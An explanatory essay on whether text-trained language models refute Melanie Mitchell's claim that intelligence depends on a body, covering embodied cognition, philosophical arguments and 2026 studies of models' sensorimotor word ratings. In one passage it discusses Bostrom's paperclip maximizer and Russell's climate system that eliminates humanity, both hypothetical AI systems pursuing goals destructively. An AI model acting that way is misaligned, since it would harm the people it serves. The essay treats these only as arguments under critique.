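# Do language models show that intelligence needs no body? Melanie Mitchell's fourth fallacy and the reply from text-trained AI

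## What Mitchell called a fallacy

Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether intelligence depends on having a body. Since the 1950s, most people who build computers have assumed that it doesn't. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, challenged that assumption in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists "intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies that lead people to expect humanlike AI too soon. Chatbots without bodies have since become good at writing, programming and mathematics, and a common reply is that they prove her wrong. Her argument contains several claims, and whether chatbots refute it depends on what those claims are.

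Mitchell studies how people and machines form abstract concepts and analogies. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she was a high school mathematics teacher when she read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and persuaded Hofstadter to give her an internship. In her 2021 paper, she tries to explain why AI repeatedly goes through "springs" of bold forecasts and heavy investment, followed by "winters" of disappointment. She finished her doctorate in 1990, during a winter, and was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The other three fallacies are that success on narrow tasks lies on a continuous path to general intelligence, that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines, and that words like "read" and "understand" describe what programs do.

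A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually then train it further. A text-only model takes in only text, both in training and in use, while a multimodal model also learns from images, sound or other data. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) concede in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, their report on a Santa Fe workshop, that every computer has a body in the trivial sense that it is a physical object. The dispute is over whether sensing and acting matter to intelligence. Embodied cognition is the research programme based on the view that human thinking depends on the body's perception, action and emotion.

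Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for outside the system of symbols. Millhouse and colleagues illustrate why grounding is a problem. "x is a dog" implies "x is a mammal", and "x is a snake" implies "x is a reptile". The two inferences have the same form, so the form alone can't determine which symbol means *mammal* and which means *reptile*. Embodied-cognition theorists often answer that human concepts are tied to seeing, touching and moving, and that these ties connect the symbols to things.

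### From the mind as computer to the brain in a vat

Mitchell begins with the information-processing model of mind, which psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century. In this model, the mind takes in information, stores it, processes it and produces an output. The body serves as a source of input and a means of output, and thinking happens in between. If that is right, one could in theory separate thinking from the rest of the body, and even upload it to a computer.

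The same idea entered AI through the physical symbol system hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. Their hypothesis is that such a machine has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" means action of human scope, in which behaviour suits the system's own ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation,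 within some limits of speed and complexity.

Mitchell takes this hypothesis as a founding statement of disembodied AI, because it allows a digital computer to have general intelligence without any non-symbolic process of brain or body. That is fair, with two qualifications. First, Newell and Simon did require a link to the world. By their definition, an expression designates an object only if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. They didn't specify what kind of link was needed, and the definition doesn't require hands or eyes. Second, they called the hypothesis empirical and said it could be false, so "fallacy" is a slightly harsh word for it.

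Statistical methods and neural networks displaced symbolic AI as the dominant approach in the 1990s and 2000s, but Mitchell thinks their builders kept the same assumption. She compares a deep neural network to the philosopher's "brain-in-a-vat" because it passively takes in data and outputs instructions without acting in the world through a body. She allows that robots and self-driving cars differ, but judged their physical interactions quite limited at the time. She barely discusses LLMs, and mentions GPT-3, an early one from OpenAI, only to illustrate the first fallacy. Yet a text-only model fits the brain-in-a-vat comparison better than anything she discusses under the fourth.

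### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

The assumption that intelligence sits wholly in the brain can lead people to measure the brain's computing power and wait for hardware to match it. Mitchell's main example is an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) put the most trust in a method that starts from the brain's roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, or FLOP/s. Mitchell comments "No body needed!" on Carlsmith's conclusion that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the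 brain does, given the right software.

Mitchell is right about the assumption. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith assumes from the outset that a powerful enough computer can perform any cognitive task the brain can, and he treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a software problem and producing code that solves it. This definition excludes the body before he calculates anything. But Carlsmith is a poor example of overconfidence, because he warned that the software might be very hard to create, and that even if his numbers were right, AI as capable as the brain would not necessarily arrive soon.

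Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a leading proponent of the view Mitchell attacks, is a better example for her. She quotes him predicting that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources. The brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks then had billions, a gap he expected hardware engineers to close. Hinton later lowered his estimate of what machines need. In an interview that Digital Scholarship excerpts, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than a person does. When asked about bodies in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* (2023), he said that machines could in principle think without any sensorimotor experience, but that in practice sensory input makes an intelligent system much easier to build.

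### The evidence from human beings

Mitchell counters this view with research on people. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures controlling thought are richly connected to those controlling sensing and movement. She quotes the neuroscientist Don Tucker, who wrote, "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." She also cites the psychologist Rebecca Fincher-Kiefer, who holds that people store concepts in forms tied to perception, action and emotion rather than as abstract symbols. Finally, she draws on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's work in linguistics on bodily metaphor. English speakers *grasp* an argument and *fall behind* with their work, and Lakoff and Johnson take such phrases to show that people reason about abstract things through physical experience.

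Tucker's remark is about wiring, and a connection between two brain areas does not by itself show that reasoning relies on it. Several speakers at the April 2022 workshop had more direct results, which Millhouse and colleagues summarise. Daniel Casasanto, a psychologist at Cornell, cited experiments in which impairing motor regions of the brain with magnetic stimulation also impaired the understanding of related words, which is evidence that those regions contribute causally to understanding. Penny Pexman of the University of Calgary found that people more easily recognise words for things a body can readily interact with, such as "ball", than words such as "democracy", but she said that her work does not support strong versions of embodiment. Louise Connell of Maynooth University tested what best predicts which words people judge to be similar. Associations with the senses and body parts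 predicted the judgments consistently, but a model built from the way words are distributed in text always predicted them better. Together, these results suggest that human concepts depend partly on the body.

All of this evidence is also about one species. An early reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objects that embodied cognition shows at most that a mind without a body is probably harder for humans to create.

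### Reason without emotion

Mitchell ends her discussion of the fourth fallacy by arguing that AI researchers tend to aim at a "pure intelligence" free of emotion, irrational bias and bodily needs, when these may be part of what makes intelligence possible. She uses this point to criticize two well-known arguments about the dangers of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, and imagines a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources making paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell objects that both men seem to picture a machine with superhuman intelligence but no basic common sense.

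This reading can be challenged, because Bostrom's thesis concerns what a machine wants, and a machine could know that people object to becoming paperclips and carry on regardless. But Mitchell's deeper objection still stands. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can exist apart from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thinking and goals. Human intelligence seems to her to be a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of selfhood and autonomy, and common sense, and it is "not at all clear" that these can be separated.

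That sentence only places the burden of proof on the other side, but Mitchell went further when she discussed the paper on a podcast. According to the Jim Rutt Show's rough *Transcript of Currents 036*, the host described a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who lost his emotions through brain damage and could no longer decide what to have for breakfast. Mitchell replied that most of the evidence is against intelligence without emotion. When the host asked whether the same would have to be true of a machine, she answered that nobody knows enough about intelligence to say.

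### Four claims under one heading

At least four different claims can shelter under "intelligence is all in the brain" is a fallacy:

- The explanatory claim: nobody can understand human intelligence apart from the body and its surroundings.
- The developmental claim: a system can acquire general intelligence only by acting in the world with a body.
- The integration claim: reasoning, emotion, selfhood and common sense come together and may not be separable.
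- The necessity claim: nothing without a body can be generally intelligent.

Mitchell plainly asserts the explanatory claim. Her clearest statement of it comes from a talk at an earlier Santa Fe workshop, in March 2021. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the talk. According to that summary, nothing beyond the brain is responsible for intelligence, but intelligence and learning are "difficult to understand" unless one views the brain as part of a body in a particular environment. Only evidence about people could count against the explanatory claim, for instance if a theory of human concepts that ignored the body predicted what people do as well as its rivals did.

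Paralysis is the usual counterexample. Readers of the paper pointed out to Mitchell that Stephen Hawking did brilliant physics while almost completely immobile, an argument she dismissed on the podcast. More careful versions came up at the 2022 workshop. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa described patients who remained conscious, with their thinking largely intact, while temporarily paralysed by drugs, and a commenter added that people with locked-in syndrome have written books by blinking. These cases are good evidence that thinking can continue without bodily movement. But the same commenter noted that the locked-in patients had developed their minds through years of dealing with the world. They may still think with concepts that their bodies helped to form.

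Mitchell is less definite about the developmental claim. The 2021 workshop summary attributes to this fallacy the belief that machine learning can extract common sense from data "without substantial interaction with the world". It replies only that human learning depends deeply on such interaction. Linda Smith, a psychologist at Indiana University, gave details at the 2022 workshop. She fits babies with sensors that record what they see and hear. In the first three months they see mostly faces. Crawlers of eight to ten months see mostly things on or near the floor, and toddlers who can walk see much richer scenes, which they choose by exploring. Children learned an object's name more reliably when the object was close and central in their view as a parent named it, and holding the object also helped.

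Nobody at the workshop seriously disputed that bodies matter to human development, but participants disagreed about whether machines need them. One proposal was to train a network on recordings from babies, so that it would get the data without having to act. Smith said that researchers had already tried this and that the data did help, but that learning from such data was different from an infant's ability to generate useful data in any new situation. A machine that became generally intelligent without ever acting in the world would refute the developmental claim. It would do little to undermine Mitchell's own list of what machines need for common sense, because that list doesn't include a body. It consists of basic and perhaps innate knowledge of space, time, causality, objects and other agents, together with abstraction and analogy.

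Mitchell asserts integration as a description of humans and only raises it as a possibility for everything else. In the March 2021 talk, she treated "pure" intelligence as a separate, fifth fallacy. She said it would be too hasty to dismiss human curiosity, imitation and cooperation as quirks of one species, because any general intelligence might need something like them. A machine with sound reasoning and common sense but no emotions or sense of self would be evidence against integration. But researchers would have to establish that the machine had no emotions, and they have no agreed way of doing that even for animals.

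Most of her critics attack the necessity claim, but she never states it in the paper. The word "fallacy" and the gibe at Carlsmith hint at it. On the podcast she said that humanlike AI may not be possible in a disembodied machine that cannot ground its concepts in the real world, but also that she thought intelligent machines were very possible. By January 2022 she was treating the matter as an open question. In a set of lecture slides named after the paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, she asks, "How embodied (and socially/culturally embedded) does intelligence need to be?"

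The necessity claim is the easiest of the four to refute, because it would take only one generally intelligent machine without a body. That machine would barely affect the explanatory claim, just as a pocket calculator reveals little about how children learn to add. It would start to count against the explanatory claim only if it also predicted the details of human thought, including human mistakes, so well that psychologists no longer needed the body to explain them.

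## The reply from broad competence without a body

Many people think that a generally intelligent machine without a body already exists. Their argument, the competence reply, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Large language models have no bodies.
2. They are competent across many domains.
3. Competence that broad is what "general intelligence" means, or is at least good evidence of it.
4. So general intelligence does not need a body.

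The conclusion contradicts the necessity claim. It also counts against the developmental claim, because these models learned without a body. It does not address how human minds work.

### From forum threads to *Nature*

In 2021 Mitchell's critics had no broadly competent machine to point to, so they mostly attacked her inference from people to machines. The early reply on the Effective Altruism Forum came from the user Eevee, who posted Mitchell's paper there two days after it appeared. Eevee thought Mitchell wrongly assumed that general AI would have to resemble the human mind.

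Richard Ngo, replying in the same thread, called embodied cognition "a very slippery concept". Ngo pointed out that if human concepts are special because they are multimodal, the same should hold for the concepts of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions. Programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) already perceive and act. Anyone who thinks these programs still lack something important has to explain what a body would add.

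A LessWrong post from the same year, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, treats the question as one of computing power. The reviewer reasons that if people use their eyes and hands to do geometry, matching a person might take 2, 10 or even 100 times the computing power of a brain, but that such factors won't matter in the long run. The reviewer also guesses, using an admittedly crude rule, that GPT-3 had about 1% of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%.

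A commenter replied that practically all of a person's computing happens in the brain, and that a body is useful instead because it lets a learner run experiments. A baby can push a block, then leave it alone, and compare what happens. Thousands of hours of video of blocks don't offer that kind of control. This is a better argument for the developmental claim than anything in Mitchell's paper. But the commenter allowed that a good enough simulation might also work, so the argument requires only that a learner can intervene in things, with or without a body.

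### Chalmers and the floating man

In a January 2023 address, published as *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argued against the thesis that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could. He includes bodily senses, such as the feeling of where one's limbs are, and says his arguments work equally well if one adds the ability to move.

Chalmers's historical model is the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in an instant, fully formed, with his eyes covered. The man floats in air he can't feel, with his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence, though not that of his limbs or of anything outside him. Chalmers admits that the example is imperfect. The man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may well feel the position of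 his body. He is thinking without using most of his senses, which is different from never having had any.

Chalmers therefore imagines a stricter case, a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental images. An AI system of this kind might judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in that description seems contradictory. Chalmers holds that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in several theories of mind, including the theory that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience and the theory that all thinking partly consists of bodily processes. He argues that in each case the evidence favours a weaker theory, on which this is true of *some* concepts or *some* thinking.

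A pure thinker could reason about logic, causes and its own thoughts, but it could not fully grasp redness, pain or dancing, or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could exchange text with people, it could learn about particular things, such as water or Barack Obama, much as a newspaper reader learns about people they have never met.

If Chalmers is right, something could think without ever having had a body. That wouldn't establish the competence reply, because thinking about prime numbers is far short of general intelligence. A conceivability argument also doesn't explain how such a mind could come to exist. Chalmers says that a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. He also says he is not arguing that LLMs think, only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent them from thinking.

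Chalmers also asked whether senses make a machine better at tasks that don't involve sensing. OpenAI had given standardised exams, such as those for law school, to one version of GPT-4 that took only text and another that also took images. The two versions usually got the same or nearly the same scores. Chalmers suggests that where the multimodal version was slightly ahead, the images may simply have contained facts that the text didn't. In his slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, he concluded that models need sensory grounding for some sorts of understanding, but not for "good enough performance on cognitive tasks". The comparison is fair evidence for that, although Chalmers acknowledges that the text-only version was trained on a vast amount of text by people who can see.

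### Aliens, vats and Stephen Hawking

By February 2026 the reply had become much bolder. In a comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current LLMs are generally intelligent, insofar as individual humans are. They discuss bodies in a single paragraph, which a reader quotes in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias" that people apply only to AI. In their view, people would consider a brain kept alive in a vat intelligent, as they would a disembodied alien that talked to them by radio. They add that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for interacting with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

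Hawking is a poor example because, as Will Conner objected on Daily Nous, he was an embodied human being. He could walk until his twenties, and he could see and hear all his life. The thesis that Chalmers attacks requires only that a thinker once had the capacity to sense, so someone who has lost some of that capacity doesn't contradict it. One commenter on the philosophy blog thread *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) even listed Hawking and Helen Keller as examples of embodied intelligence.

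The brain in a vat has a similar problem. Mitchell used it as an image of what AI lacks, and Chen and colleagues use it as an example of something plainly intelligent. Both uses can be right, because a brain taken from a living person would keep everything it had learned in a body. The radio alien is a better example because it is stipulated to have no body. But most people's willingness to call the alien intelligent shows only how they would classify a finished mind, and is no evidence about whether a mind could develop without a body.

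Conner also rejected the charge of bias. He wrote that serious defenders of embodiment don't insist on a human body, and that many of them are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands their view, general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it.

### Bodies, images and tools

On Conner's version of embodiment, it is less obvious that LLMs have no bodies. Mitchell described a network that passively takes in data, and the leading models of 2026 do more than that. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how one such model was trained. Its developers trained it on both images and text from the start, using 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of data). They then used reinforcement learning on many artificial tasks that required it to act as an agent, for example by writing code. When it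 builds a web page, it can look at a picture of the result and correct its mistakes.

A model like this acts on software, observes the effects and adjusts, which is roughly what the LessWrong commenter wanted a body for, but it has no body in the ordinary sense. Competent models therefore count against defenders of embodiment who mean that intelligence needs a physical body. The models are not a counterexample if defenders mean only that intelligence needs feedback from an environment, but in that case a machine can get what it needs from a computer terminal, and few AI researchers would disagree.

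A model without a body may still have learned from images, so claims that models learned everything "from text" need a separate check. The best recent candidate for a strong text-only model is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights DeepSeek released for anyone to download in April 2026. The company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), presents it as a language model trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro is almost certainly text-only, because the architecture in that report has no component for taking in images, whereas the report on V4.1-Flash describes a new image encoder at length.

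According to DeepSeek, V4-Pro at its highest effort setting beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests. It fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek concluded that it was three to six months behind the best models. The testing company Artificial Analysis found a similar gap. In *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), V4-Pro scores 52 on the company's Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that this index averages ten benchmarks and presents the questions as English text, so models that can process images get no direct advantage.

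A lack of images need not explain the remaining gap, since the best open-weight models of any kind scored only 54 that month. Before its final training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But DeepSeek changed the architecture and improved the data at the same time as it added images, so nobody can tell how much the images helped.

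Text was therefore enough to get within a few months of the best models on written tasks. But V4-Pro didn't learn only by reading. DeepSeek trained separate versions in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. At most, V4-Pro is evidence that text plus trial and error, without images or a body, produces broad competence at written tasks.

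### The record in 2026

Newer models do more than answer exam questions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its model matches the leading closed models on standard tests of agent work and can complete more than 95% of real-world tasks. The 95% figure is the company's own and depends heavily on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek also concedes that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

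Chen and colleagues point out that LLMs help scientists design experiments, for example by suggesting what to test next in biology and materials science. They argue that this is possible because people use language to compress what they know about reality, and a model can extract that knowledge and apply it to tasks that aren't about language.

AI results in research mathematics were modest at the start of 2026. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports describes AI-generated solutions to some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, the right expert could easily have solved any of them, and earlier mathematicians had quite possibly found the answers without publishing them.

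Success in mathematics is weak evidence against Mitchell. In discussing her second fallacy, she lists complex mathematical problems among the tasks that are comparatively easy for machines. So she would have expected a bodiless machine to prove a new theorem before a machine could clear a table.

In the 2021 forum thread, Ngo remarked that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, mathematics and physics might be too. Bill Benzon objected a year later that chess and Go are finite games on small boards, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. The distinction was reasonable, but Ngo's guess has held up better.

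Mitchell's own examples of hard problems make a fairer test. Her abstract names three technologies that had proved much harder than people expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. The paper also lists conversation among the things that people do without effort but that are hardest for machines. Of the three technologies, only conversational companions don't have to move through the physical world, so conversation is the right test of what a machine without a body can do.

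Machines have done well at conversation. In March 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego ran a Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and try to tell people from machines. Erika Johnson writes in an article for the university that the judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Fooling a judge is a narrower skill than being good company for years. But Mitchell classed conversation as hard for machines, and a model with no body passed this test of it within four years of her paper.

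### Is broad competence general intelligence?

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is passing a Turing test, the middle includes gold medals at international olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any human reaches it.

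On Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed a tension in this. Chen and colleagues define intelligence by what humans can do, and controlling a body is among the things that human minds do. Yet when critics bring up motor skills, Chen and colleagues accuse them of human-centred bias. They could reply that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, or that moving about isn't a cognitive task. But embodied-cognition theorists dispute that last claim, so the definition can't settle the matter.

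The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection in the same comments. An enormous look-up table that paired every possible typed question with a good answer could pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin takes this to prove that intelligence isn't just a matter of behaviour. People infer intelligence from behaviour when they have reason to think that something similar to their own thinking produced it. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is normally enough, but not for a shopper who knows that the shop also stocks convincing fakes.

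Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't *define* intelligence, but his lookup table is less convincing as a reason to discount what LLMs do. Somebody has to fill in the table, and Maudlin says the intelligence belongs to the people who programmed it. But nobody typed in an LLM's answers one by one, and Maudlin grants that a complete table would be larger than the visible universe.

However, training data can sometimes serve the same purpose as such a table. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that tests measure skill, and that developers can raise a model's skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. This is a serious problem for exams whose questions circulate online, but much less of one for tests that involve an unproved theorem, an unpublished calculation or an event that hasn't happened yet.

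Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce intelligent behaviour. Vannacci argues that engineers know how LLMs work because they built them to predict tokens, and that this mechanism explains the behaviour without assuming understanding. On this view, establishing general intelligence in a machine would require finding behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't explain. This standard is too strict, because every machine has some mechanism that explains what it does, and so, presumably, does every brain. Engineers can also know that a network learned to predict tokens without knowing how it finds a proof. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

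Some critics would not accept any amount of test performance as proof of general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that the available benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence demands, so rising scores can't show that a model meets those demands. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that machines cannot have general intelligence. Brian Leiter writes on his blog that law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions, and judges often have decisive reasons that they don't write down. If so, the text models learn from leaves out part of human competence.

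The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that the question itself is the problem. It argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. That seems right, and it makes the competence reply easier to assess. A machine can solve hard mathematical problems, write software and hold a conversation without a body. Whether it can also understand the physical world that people write about is a separate question, which depends on how much of that world gets into text.

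## What text carries about the physical world, and what it leaves out

A text-only model can learn that glasses break without ever seeing one break, because people write about it and training rewards the model for predicting what people write.

During training, the model works through a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss:

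loss = −Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The training loss is a sum over all the tokens in the text. Suppose a story contains the sentence "The glass slid off the counter, hit the tiles and shattered." If the model predicted "shattered" with a probability of 0.5, that word adds −log 0.5, or 0.69, to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the probability was 0.9, it adds only 0.11. Over many such sentences, a model gets a lower loss if it distinguishes tiles from carpet and glass from plastic. Training therefore favors tracking what happens to objects, as far as people have written it down.

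People rarely write down how hard they grip a glass. A language model can learn that wet glasses slip, because people mention it in stories and complaints. But if people would write exactly the same words whether they gripped lightly or firmly, the training loss is the same whichever grip the model represents, so training doesn't push the model toward the correct one.

It is hard to tell from the formula how much this matters. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) argued that models trained on text alone can capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning, and that experiments should decide whether they do. Psychologists had already collected some of the data for such experiments by asking thousands of people how strongly they experience various things through each sense and body part.

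### Rating four thousand words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 English words on 18 features. Seven features were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or abstract something is. Six concerned the senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a thing through actions of the hand or foot. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

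The researchers tested two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and two multimodal ones, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They gave the models almost the same instructions that human participants had received. When a model replied that it had no body and couldn't experience anything, they asked instead how human beings experience each word.

Comparing one feature at a time can miss how features combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people think of pasta as more like noodles than roses. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as coordinates and measured the distance between every pair of words. This gave each person and each model a table of distances, with a small number for pasta and noodles and a larger one for pasta and roses. The correlation between two tables measures how similarly a person and a model arrange the words.

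For the two OpenAI models, this correlation was about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.21 lower for motor features. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor features.

Some of the drop for movement could be noise in the human ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) had students rate words in sentences, and one student's ratings typically correlated with the group's at 0.64 for the senses but only 0.47 for actions. However, Xu and colleagues also ran a check that allows for such noise, testing whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. GPT-4 did about as well as a person on all seven non-sensorimotor features, four of the six sensory features and two of the five motor ones. The other three models fell short on every sensory and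 motor feature.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be weak on movement because people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having moved. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the result gives some support to the explanatory claim, because models without bodies reproduced human concepts least well where embodied-cognition theorists would expect the body to matter most.

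### Newer models, asked and unasked

Those four models are now old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The estimated ceiling, which is the correlation expected between two groups of people, was about 0.89. Larger models came closer to that ceiling.

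The models did much worse when they could answer freely. When people list what comes to mind for an abstract noun such as "justice", they mention sights, feelings, social situations and related words. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers for 293 nouns into these four kinds and compared the mixture for each noun between models and people. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97. The human answers in this experiment were originally about German words, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave a similar result, with a highest correlation of 0.33 against a ceiling of 0.91. In the first experiment, the models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were no closer to people.

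So the models had much of the information but didn't bring it up when people would. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in Google's open Gemma models that tracked categories such as "sensorimotor" and "social". When they strengthened one of these features, the model gave more answers in that category.

The low correlations in free generation are poor evidence that models are ignorant of the physical world, because the nouns were abstract and a model's unprompted answers also depend on how its developer trained it to respond. The correlations are better evidence that LLMs don't yet work as stand-ins for human minds, which we would expect from the explanatory claim.

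### Do images help?

Xu and colleagues thought that images had made GPT-4's concepts more human. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision, and the strength of that relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides the use of images, and the same team later found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

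Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. Their 30 models included several pairs in which developers had built a multimodal model on top of a text-only one. The first task used 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big", and checked whether a model represented "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". The second task had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin.

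Across the four pairs that answered the questions, visual training raised scores by only 2.3 percentage points on average. BERT, a small text-only model from 2018, had the best overall score on the word task, at 72%. The small effect of images agrees with what Chalmers noticed in GPT-4's exam results. Yang and colleagues suggest that still pictures with captions teach a model mostly about surface appearance.

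The models did far worse than people on the visual questions, where the human volunteers scored 85% and the best model, the text-only Qwen-Max, scored 61%. On the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, Qwen-Max matched the human volunteers at 88%, and the multimodal Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92%. This is surprising, because if text simply left out the senses, one would expect models to fail on touch, taste and smell.

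Many of the visual questions required the reader to imagine a movement or a position. One was whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. Nearly everyone can answer that by trying it, but few people have written down the answer. Yang and colleagues attributed the errors to weak spatial reasoning rather than missing facts about particular objects.

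The human score came from only seven graduate students, and the strongest models in the study date from 2024. Later models follow many spatial instructions well in the robot tests described below, so the gap on these questions may have narrowed.

### Bodily information in patterns of words

When a model rates smells and movements badly, the information may be missing from text, or it may be there but hard to get by asking the model. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, tested this with word embeddings, which are much simpler than an LLM. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. These came from Chinese web pages and news, so images can't have contributed.

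The researchers had 378 Mandarin speakers rate 3,000 words, most of them for six senses and five parts of the body. They used nine-tenths of the words to fit a linear formula that turned embeddings into ratings, then predicted the ratings of the rest. They repeated this until they had a prediction for each of the 2,859 words with embeddings. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, with the highest for vision (0.78) and the lowest for taste (0.39). For "breakfast", people rated taste 4.5 out of 5 and the formula predicted 3.0.

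Taste may have come last partly because more than 80% of the words scored below 1 for it, which left few differences to predict. Chen, Parti and colleagues also point out that people find tastes and smells hard to put into words.

LLMs can improve quickly too. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of English words. On a separate set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's dissimilarities between words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the match for movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

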